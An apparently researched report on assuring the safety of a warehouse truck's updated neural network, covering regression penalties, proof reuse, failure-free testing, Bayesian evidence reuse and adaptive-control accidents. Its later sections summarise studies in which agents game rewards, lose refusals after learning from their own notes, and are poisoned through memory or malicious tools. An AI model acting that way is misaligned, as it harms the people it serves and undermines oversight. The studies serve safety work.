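Another option is to leave the old weights unchanged and add a small module with new ones. Removing the module restores the tested network exactly, but while the module is active, it can alter the output for any image. Designers could make it act only when a detector finds a reflective jacket. The update would then not affect the output for people in dark overalls, as long as the detector never mistook their overalls for a reflective jacket, so the detector would need testing too.

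Developers can also restrict what the module can do. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, an addition to a model that answers questions about images. ReFrain can veto an answer but can't replace it, so the only regression it can cause is withholding a correct answer. Its designers set the veto threshold by measuring these losses on images kept out of training. The equivalent on the truck would be a module that can request a stop but never cancel one. It could cause needless braking, but the truck would still stop for anyone the old network would have stopped for.

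### Training that penalises regressions

Yan and colleagues tried to prevent regressions during training with a method called focal distillation. Distillation trains a new network to imitate an old one's outputs. Ordinary distillation also copies the old network's mistakes, so they made imitation count more where the old network was right. Their training loss is

ordinary loss + Σ (α + βcᵢ) Dᵢ

For each training image i, Dᵢ measures how far the new network's output is from the old one's, and cᵢ is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for a given Dᵢ is six times as large when the old network was right as when it was wrong.

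When they retrained the same design, this method cut the flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of photographs, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. A heavier penalty, with β at 20, raised the flips to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old version and the new one, cut the flips to 1.70%, but it took 16 times the computation, which a truck's computer might not manage in time.

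The method works on networks with tens of millions of parameters, much larger than those engineers can formally verify, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an individual case. It also gives the same weight to every photograph the old network got right, so the new one could have a low flip rate and still fail on the few cases that matter most for safety. Xie and colleagues later studied updates to language-processing models and expressed the requirement as a strict limit, possibly zero, on the flip rate. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, they then relaxed the limit into a training penalty.

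### Reusing a proof after the weights change

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, such as all versions of an image in which each pixel differs from the original by up to 2 parts in 255. Verification is slow, and until recently verifiers had to start again whenever the weights changed.

Ugare and colleagues build on a method called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the network's safety margin. If the bound is zero or more, the verifier has proved the property. If it is negative, either the property is false or the calculation was too rough. Much of the roughness comes from neurons that pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise, because the verifier may be unable to determine which they will do over a range of inputs. It therefore picks one such neuron, splits the problem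 into an "on" case and an "off" case, and calculates a bound for each. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when every branch ends in a bound of at least zero.

The IVAN tool keeps the tree of splits from the old network's proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from what remains. In a small example, this takes three bound calculations instead of nine. IVAN recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so the finished proof is as strong as one made from scratch, and reusing the old tree can't make a property that the update has broken appear to hold.

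Tests of IVAN covered networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons. When weights were rounded to save memory, reusing work from the earlier proof made new proofs about image classifiers 2.4 times faster on average and up to 43 times faster. For a set of small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance, proofs were 3.8 times faster on average. A later test changed every weight at random to see how large an update the method could handle.

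| Random change to each weight | Speed compared with starting afresh, across five networks |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

At 10%, reuse was slower than a fresh start for four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than those from practical methods such as rounding and fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but these experiments didn't include networks retrained on new data. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses proofs in a related way, also warns that after a large change, many old results no longer apply and the search may take longer than a fresh start.

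Reusing verification results can fail to save time even when the weights don't change. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied the reuse of partial results between different questions about one network. On networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons, an existing reuse method nearly doubled the speed of verification in some cases and slowed it by up to 14% in others. The effect depended heavily on how the network had been trained. Their own tool reuses results only when it predicts that doing so will save time, and it was 1.13 times as fast as the existing method on average.

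*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* describes a method that attaches a certificate to the network for each property that engineers have verified. It then uses the certificates to generate extra training data that helps the network retain those properties while it learns something new. The method effectively maintained the verified properties in tests that included collision avoidance and simple image recognition. It is probably the closest of these methods to what the truck's manufacturer wants, but it too depends on verification, which according to the paper is possible only for small to medium-sized networks.

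The truck's depth network is far larger than any of these, which makes it harder to verify. Verification also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody can write one that covers all images of a person 1.2 metres away. Engineers could at best prove that small pixel changes to one jacket image don't stop the truck from braking. They would need a separate proof for every other image, and none of those proofs would cover a person crouching in a position the cameras had never recorded.

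## How much evidence each new version needs

Nobody can prove that the truck's depth network will recognise everyone in front of it, so the manufacturer needs other evidence that it seldom fails. It can get some by running the network for a long time and counting its dangerous failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, calls heavier reliance on such testing inevitable for machine learning, because engineers can't check a learned design by retracing how they derived it from its requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 already recommends this kind of testing, called probabilistic testing, for software, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4.

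### The failure-free test

Suppose the network has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without one is

e^(−λt)

The engineers want to show that λ is below a limit, r. They choose t so that a network exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives

t = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3/r

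A network with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to finish without a failure. If the network finishes without one, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r. The 95% describes the method, which would wrongly pass a network whose failure rate is exactly r one time in 20.

The limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the truck's network needs 3 million hours without a failure. One truck running around the clock would take 342 years. The fleet of 1,000 trucks, also running around the clock, would take 125 days, provided every truck runs the same version throughout.

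A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days. Even a network with one-tenth of the allowed failure rate would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours.

Each change to the network starts the count again:

| How often the network changes | Fleet hours per version | Failures per million hours that a clean record can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
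| Every 125 days | 3 million | More than 1 |
| Every quarter | 2.2 million | More than 1.4 |
| Every week | 168,000 | More than 18 |
| Every night | 24,000 | More than 125 |
| Every night, separately on each truck | 24 | More than 125,000 |

With nightly changes, each version runs so briefly that, even if every version is excellent, the bound is 125 times weaker than SIL 2 requires and too weak even for SIL 1. Quarterly retraining also falls short, because the manufacturer would replace each version about a month before it had run long enough.

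### What the test assumes

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but drift can change the rate and failures can come in clusters. If a truck passes the same badly lit rack 100 times, those passes are not 100 independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

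The test hours must also represent normal use. Three million hours spent mostly in empty aisles at night would reveal little about the day shift. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

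Finally, somebody has to notice every failure, but most dangerous failures of the depth network happen with nobody in front of the truck and leave no trace. If the manufacturer detected one in ten dangerous failures, it would need 30 million hours without a detected failure, which would take the fleet 3.4 years.

A log of failures may not be enough if it doesn't record what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that a log that doesn't distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

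### Why a good record belongs to one version

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the probability of at least t more hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A clean record therefore gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. After its 125 clean days, the truck fleet would have a 50% chance of another 125 without a dangerous failure and about a 26% chance of a clean year. These odds are consistent with passing the test, because a network just inside the SIL 2 limit would still have almost nine dangerous failures a year across the fleet.

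Airliners have a much stricter target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds that the next billion will also be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing can't establish such low rates unless there are already very strong reasons to expect them.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that engineers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

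They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers have found and fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks, one such fault would cause an error about once every five years.

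SIL 2 is 1,000 times less demanding than the airliner target, so these papers don't rule out testing one version of the truck's network. They raise more concern about changing the network. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

A record of steady improvement doesn't solve this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that a trend can be upward even if some updates make the system worse. A model fitted to the trend would not reflect a bad latest update until the next failure. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that standard statistical methods therefore assume any change to a system or its use invalidates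 the earlier evidence. They consider it unaffordable to repeat a large test campaign for every new version of a driverless car.

### How much an earlier version's record can count

Discarding the old network's record completely seems wasteful if the new network is nearly the same. Bayesian inference can count that record as partial evidence. The assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. But the ordinary method requires a probability for every possible rate, and people rarely have grounds for so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

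*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this to fatal accidents, which human drivers had at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car is at least as safe, the failure-free test requires 275 million miles. According to Strigini (2021), this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour.

Suppose the developers are already 90% confident that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple, separately verified safety system. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is only just too dangerous. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the car is safe enough is

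0.9e^(−εn) ÷ (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

Here p is the human rate and ε is the goal, one hundredth of p. Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles. With only 10% confidence at the start, the car would need 476 million miles, more than the ordinary test requires. A favourable prior belief therefore saves a lot of driving, but the developers have to justify it.

Now suppose the company updates the software after those 69 million miles, and is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The worst case then has three possibilities, and each becomes less likely if it predicts the clean record poorly:

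| Possibility | Weight before any driving | Weight after 69 million miles on the old version and 19 million on the new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions meet the goal | 0.89 | 0.882 |
| Both are only just too dangerous | 0.10 | 0.038 |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just too dangerous | 0.01 | 0.008 |

Dividing 0.882 by the total of the last column gives 95% confidence in the new version. The old version's miles make it less likely that both versions are dangerous. They don't reduce the weight of the last possibility, because an almost perfect old version would also have driven them without a fatality. Reducing that weight requires miles driven by the new version.

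The result depends heavily on how confident the company is in the update. With complete confidence, the new version would need no further miles. At 80% confidence, it would need about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the company has no direct grounds for believing that the new version meets the goal, only a rather weak belief about how the two versions compare.

If the same beliefs are scaled to the truck's limit of one failure per million hours, the first network would need 31 days of fleet operation instead of 125. Its successor would need about nine more days at 99% confidence and about 11 weeks at 80%. If the first network had run for 42 days without a failure, a successor at 99% confidence would need no test time.

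It is hard to justify a figure such as 99%, however. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer with no other information. The expected chance that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If the manufacturer applied this to its updates, ten good updates would support 92% confidence that the next one is good, and reaching 99% would take 98 good updates. Confirming that all 98 were good would also take operating time.

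Evidence from the old version also supports less confidence as updates accumulate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prove that even an unlimited record of the old version's operation cannot guarantee more confidence in a new version than the assessor has that the change did no harm. Only operating the new version can raise confidence further. If each nightly update has an independent 1% chance of making the network worse, confidence that the latest version is no worse than the last well-tested one falls to 94% after six nights. Experience with the old network alone can then no longer support a 95% claim, however much of it there is.

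The theorem covers "unconditional improvement", where the assessor's confidence in the change is the same however safe the old version turns out to be. This condition suits a design that adds an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle, since every failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one. A module that can request a stop but never cancel one would also qualify. The condition is much harder to justify for a retrained network, because retraining can cause regressions anywhere.

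Without this condition, a longer record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. A very long clean record is more likely if the old version is almost perfect than if it only meets the goal, so the last row of the table gains weight compared with the first.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) estimate how much old evidence still counts when operating conditions change. In their example, a car with unchanged software has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then under their assumptions 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for future work.

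A manufacturer can also limit the harm from a new version while collecting evidence about its safety. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes keeping early use small and extending it as safe operation accumulates. If ten trucks ran a new network for the first month, they would log only 7,200 hours of operation, so the evidence would still be weak, but a serious fault would affect ten trucks instead of 1,000.

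### Testing one update after another

Even a sound test will pass some bad updates if the manufacturer uses it often enough. The failure-free test gives a network exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. If 50 unacceptable updates each have that chance, independently of one another, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Most manufacturers will propose fewer bad updates than that. If five of the 50 are bad, the probability is 23%, which is still high for a protective stop.

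The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 50 updates means that each test may pass a network at the limit only 0.1% of the time. Each test then requires 6.9/r hours instead of 3/r, so the truck fleet would need 288 days per update. Testing all 50 in turn would take 39 years, compared with 17 without the correction.

Repeated tests on a fixed set of images can make a network look better than it is, although they take much less work. Suppose the engineers train 20 candidate networks, all of which misjudge 1% of scenes in the long run. On a test set of 10,000 scenes, each will make about 100 errors, give or take ten. If their errors vary independently, the best score among the 20 will be about 81 errors. The engineers would then release that network as a 19% improvement, though it is no better than the others. In practice, networks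 trained on similar data make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect.

Reusing the test set for the next release makes this worse, because the engineers have learnt which scenes cause trouble. They may collect similar images for training or keep adjustments that happen to help on those 10,000 scenes. The score gradually comes to measure how well the network suits the test set. The old scenes are still useful for finding regressions, but a claim about the failure rate must be based on scenes that played no part in development.

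Machine-learning competitions have the same problem when entrants submit many models against one hidden test set. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that researchers have ranked such entries using methods from differential privacy, which limit how much each result reveals about the data. These methods can't evaluate a model that uses inputs the test set doesn't contain, so if the truck gained a second camera, its manufacturer would still have to collect new images.

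Feng and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, the gradual decline that drug researchers call bio-creep, which can happen when a new version only has to be almost as good as the last one. They simulated a medical classifier and measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Their rule allowed a new version to be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next.

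When each update only had to pass a comparison with the latest approved version, the system approved about ten versions. Each approved version passed its comparison, but sensitivity fell from 0.788 in the original version to 0.715 in the final one, and specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719.

Comparing each update with the original prevents that decline, but updates can still undo earlier improvements. In a simulation where the proposed versions improved and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy repeatedly lost improvements because it approved nearly every version that was about as good as the original. The final sensitivity was 0.749, compared with 0.799 under a stricter policy.

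The stricter policy combines two corrections. The first, called gate-keeping, requires an update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. The second is a fixed budget for the risk of wrong approvals. Each new test uses part of this budget, and the policy regains some when old tests drop out of a moving time window. A variant also regains some when it approves a clearly better version, which is called alpha-investing. Every test uses monitoring data collected after the developer proposed the update.

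With these corrections, sensitivity in the first simulation fell only from 0.788 to 0.778. However, the corrections also slow the approval of good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity over the whole run averaged 0.753 under the strict policy, 0.770 when updates had to match only the last version, and 0.790 when the system approved everything.

The corrections also depend on stable conditions. In one simulation, the better of two versions could later become the worse. The strict policy averaged a sensitivity of 0.687, compared with 0.712 for keeping the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier error guarantees hold only if the data have the same distribution throughout. This is a serious limitation, since drift is the main reason for updating a model. Feng and colleagues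 suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automated approval in between.

### Simulation and faster testing

A manufacturer could try to avoid the wait by testing in a simulator. If 100 computers each simulated a truck at 100 times real speed, they would cover 3 million hours in 12.5 days. The manufacturer could also test a version before any truck ran it.

Butler and Finelli found that faster testing was not enough for their target. Even for a slow system that receives one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last bug that had to be found would take 42 years. They added that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Both objections are weaker for the truck because SIL 2 requires far fewer hours, and a simulator contains the exact distance to every simulated person, so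 it can check the network's answers automatically.

Testers can save more time with importance sampling, which means simulating rare, dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If 2% of people wear reflective jackets, the simulator might put jackets on 50% and count each failure involving a jacket as 0.04 of a failure. This correction relies on the 2% figure, so at a site where jackets are compulsory, it would understate those failures by a factor of 50.

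The main difficulty is knowing whether the simulator resembles the warehouse. If it draws reflective fabric too dimly, the network could pass 3 million simulated hours and still misjudge a real reflective jacket. More hours would not reveal the error, because every hour would contain it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that accelerated methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed information, and they cite Zhao and colleagues, who call for a stronger statistical basis for claims about simulation fidelity. The sandbox tests in *Governed Capability Evolution* likewise missed faults that shadow running caught.

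Shadow running avoids the problem of artificial images, and the fleet could gather 3 million hours that way in 125 days. But the version can't change during that time, and the manufacturer still needs true distances to compare with the network's estimates.

Simulation is probably most useful for strengthening the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference. With the earlier figures, raising the prior confidence that the network meets its goal from 10% to 90% would cut the fleet's test from 216 days to 31. To justify 90% confidence, the manufacturer would need evidence that its simulator had correctly predicted how earlier networks performed on real trucks.

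## How systems that learn in service have failed

A truck that changes its own network every night never runs one version long enough to build up a useful safety record. Its manufacturer has to rely on the learning process itself, so past failures of such processes matter. Few of the known cases come from commercial safety functions, where the standards allow little online learning. Most of the evidence comes from experimental aircraft, simulations and laboratory tests of AI agents.

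### When the data stop being informative

The truck's brake model is prone to covariance wind-up on long runs without braking, when the gain matrix, which sets how far an error moves the estimate, keeps growing. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, 500 steps without braking multiply the matrix by 0.99⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 152. At ten measurements a second, this takes 50 seconds.

Suppose the truck then brakes at half strength. Its true deceleration at full braking is still 4 m/s², but a bump in the floor makes the sensors read 2.4 m/s² instead of 2. If the truck had been braking regularly, this reading would have moved the estimate from 4 to 4.008. After the quiet stretch, it moves the estimate to 4.48. The truck now calculates that it can stop from 3 m/s in 1.00 metres, but it needs 1.13.

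Engineers can find this fault before release by testing the system on a long uneventful run followed by a noisy reading. They would miss it if the test involved frequent braking to collect data quickly.

Control theorists discovered a more serious problem in the early 1980s. They had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable if the engineers' model had the right structure and only its numbers were unknown. Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated such controllers on a machine whose model left out some fast dynamics, like the slight springiness of a real mechanism. According to the model, the machine would stay stable at any feedback gain (how strongly the controller reacts), but the simulated machine became unstable once the gain exceeded about 17.

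A small, persistent vibration in the measurements could be enough to push the gain past the limit, because the controller could never remove the error that the vibration caused and the learning rule kept adjusting the gain. The machine could run normally for a long time first, so it would pass a short test. The proofs were correct, but they didn't cover a machine with the extra dynamics. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between stability and performance turned the field towards stable designs.

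### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew as high as 108 kilometres, where its tail surfaces had almost no effect. During re-entry they quickly became effective again. One of the three aircraft had a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96, to cope with this change. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the controller's gain changer, which worked separately in each axis (pitch, roll and yaw). It raised the gain until the control loop was about to oscillate, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset level.

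The controller flew 65 times, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere. It steadied the aircraft earlier in re-entry. Its adjustments, together with duplicate circuits and automatic monitors, also compensated for failed electronic components so well that pilots generally didn't notice the failures. This was also a drawback, because pilots can't allow for a fault they don't know about.

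The gain changer relied on the size of one vibration, but other things could alter that signal. Electrical noise could look like oscillation and drive the gain down when the aircraft needed high gain. On one flight, control became so poor that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. Large or rapid pilot commands could saturate the electronics and hide the vibration, so the gain rose past the safe value. The control surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as they could move, in an oscillation that sustained itself. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because pitch and roll used the same surfaces and pitch control was using all their movement.

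*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the fatal flight of 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, later switched to manual thrusters, but the aircraft had yawed off its heading and went into a spin. After three revolutions it came out of the spin into a dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

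Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but that the electrical disturbance started the accident. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control, but he apparently forgot to do so under a very heavy workload. Ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he was looking good. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

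Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more of the blame on the controller. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the reconstructed MH-96 lost control much as it had in 1967. A modern adaptive controller recovered. It subtracts the part of any error that arises because a surface has reached its limit, and learns only from the rest. This addresses a weakness of the old design. But Dydek and colleagues also claim that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which is more than a simulation can show. Their simulation didn't reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin or include the cockpit display or the ground crew.

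Testing had already revealed the controller's weakness. Engineers had seen the control surfaces reach their maximum speed in the simulator, and Barshi and colleagues list the tendency to oscillate as known. The wingtip experiment, however, hadn't undergone environmental testing. Managers hadn't required it because they didn't consider the equipment critical to flight, and this was the first time the equipment had operated at high altitude. An impact analysis of that small change might have helped more than another test of the controller.

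### A learning controller with limits

In early 2006, NASA tested a more elaborate learning system on a heavily modified F-15. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in total. A learning rule could update the weights 80 times a second whenever the aircraft's response differed from that of a reference model.

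To restrict this learning, the engineers capped each weight and set dead zones so that the networks ignored small errors. To choose the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and added 20% to the errors they saw. They also ran the networks on a separate research computer, while the flight-critical computer enforced limits and ran safety monitors.

In the test, software froze the left half of the horizontal tail, either at its position for steady flight or with an offset of 2 or 4 degrees. Pulling or pushing the stick then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. These are their ratings for precise tracking:

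| Offset of the frozen surface | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

Pilot A found the aircraft more responsive with learning on, and in one test the network cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. In two of the three tests, Pilot B ran into a roll oscillation sustained by the pilot's own corrections. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this to a weight that fed roll measurements into the pitch control. Changing a different weight would have cured it, but that weight hardly moved because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, the range of small errors the network ignored to avoid learning from noise. A smaller dead zone would help, but would make the controller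 more sensitive to noise.

The pilots were learning too, as Pilot A's first column shows. With the network off, the rating improved from 5 to 3 because the pilot had more practice. Both pilots also got into the habit of moving the stick diagonally, which made pitch and roll responses rise and fall together and may have affected what the networks learnt.

Engineers later reproduced the roll problem in a model by freezing the weights at their final values, so an offline test of that version would have caught it, but nobody had those weights until Pilot B had flown with them. The same failure and task led to different weights with different pilots, so a test programme would have needed enough pilots to find the bad weights. The limits are still a considerable improvement on the X-15, whose gain could rise past the point of stability.

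### Common cases crowding out rare ones

A warehouse truck's camera records thousands of images of empty aisles for every image of a pedestrian. Suppose one image in 5,000 shows a person, and each image moves one shared parameter 0.1% of the way towards the value that suits that image. By the time the next person appears, the images of empty aisles have undone more than 99% of the adjustment made for the last one. At ten images a second, this takes about eight minutes. The truck's average error may well be falling during that time.

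TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that continuous reinforcement can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, but it gives no example from a system in service. If a system had learned to overlook pedestrians, for example, a release test with many pedestrians would expose the problem, but a test on a typical day's images would not.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI agents whose model weights did not change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, they let agents carry out harmless tasks and save short notes on how they had done them. They then gave the agents harmful instructions and retrieved up to three relevant notes at each step. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that succeeded, for notes collected in advance.

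| Model | Household tasks, without and with notes | Web browser tasks, without and with notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 21.2, 29.0 | 37, 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1, 39.0 | 17, 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5, 36.4 | 48, 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3, 28.6 | 39, 53 |

The notes contained many ways to complete tasks but nothing about when to refuse. Prompt length doesn't explain the result, because the rates stayed close to their starting levels when Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. Some of the increase has a more innocent cause. In 39% of the household cases they examined for Claude, the notes mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously failed. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests as well.

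If the notes are collected in advance, a manufacturer could catch this before release by testing the agent with its memory loaded. But a single release test can't cover a memory that keeps growing. When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rates rose early and never returned to their starting levels, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

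### Learning from results the system helped to cause

Suppose a truck learnt when to stop from a log of whether each stop had been necessary. If it stopped for a person who then stepped back unharmed, the log would record the stop as unnecessary, just as a hospital's records can count a successful alert as a false alarm. The truck would then learn to stop less often from the very stops that had protected people. Testing it against its own log would not reveal the problem, because the log contains the same error, but testing it on scenes that people had labelled independently would.

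A learner can also find an easy way to earn its reward. TR 5469 describes a camera system rewarded for detecting people. The system could score highly by following the same people around while missing critical events elsewhere. One suggested safeguard is an independent system that checks whether the reward was deserved.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied this in language-model agents. In one example, a customer service agent learnt from feedback that refunds please customers, and started offering them to people who hadn't asked. In another, a medical agent that had succeeded by reassuring patients recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, against somebody's interests, more than 60% of the time. The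 researchers wrote the agents' histories by hand, so the figure measures how easily a bad history influences an agent. It doesn't measure how often agents would acquire one, although simulated conversations gave similar results.

In one test, a coding agent summarised its own strategies over three rounds of programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In other tests, models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became steadily less safe. One computer-using agent stopped avoiding phishing sites after its self-training.

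*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that unsafe strategies can also spread when agents imitate each other, and that current training methods offer limited protection. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work on self-changing agents for comparing overall safety before and after the change without tracing individual failures to what the agent had learnt. The criticism is fair, though a 45-point fall in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing with a standard set of harmful requests before release would have revealed that fall, but the agent changed without a release.

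### Hostile and careless teachers

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it large amounts of offensive material, and within a day Tay was posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. The company had run user studies and stress tests before the launch, but said it had overlooked this kind of attack. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour it had learnt.

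Poisoning means deliberately feeding a learner harmful examples. Attackers can do this to both offline and online learners. With offline learning, engineers have a chance to inspect the data and test the result before anyone uses it, but an online learner may act on a bad example straight away.

AI agents can pick up bad material from the internet as well as from their users. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents looking for new software tools failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) added misleading entries to agents' memories through deliberate injection, unreliable tool outputs and biased feedback. The agents became substantially less safe, and static warnings in their instructions were not enough to prevent this. This evidence is experimental, but unreliable tool outputs and biased feedback do not require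 an attacker. For example, a busy warehouse worker who presses "resume" after every stop without looking would teach a learning truck that its stops were mistakes.

A release test can measure how a system responds to known kinds of bad teaching, but it can't show what people will teach the system after release.

### Trying untested actions on live equipment

A system that learns from rewards has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Researchers call this exploration. A simple method is to choose an action at random 1% of the time. A truck that makes ten decisions a second would then make one random decision every ten seconds on average. Most would be harmless in an empty aisle, but the truck would make them just as often when the aisle isn't empty.

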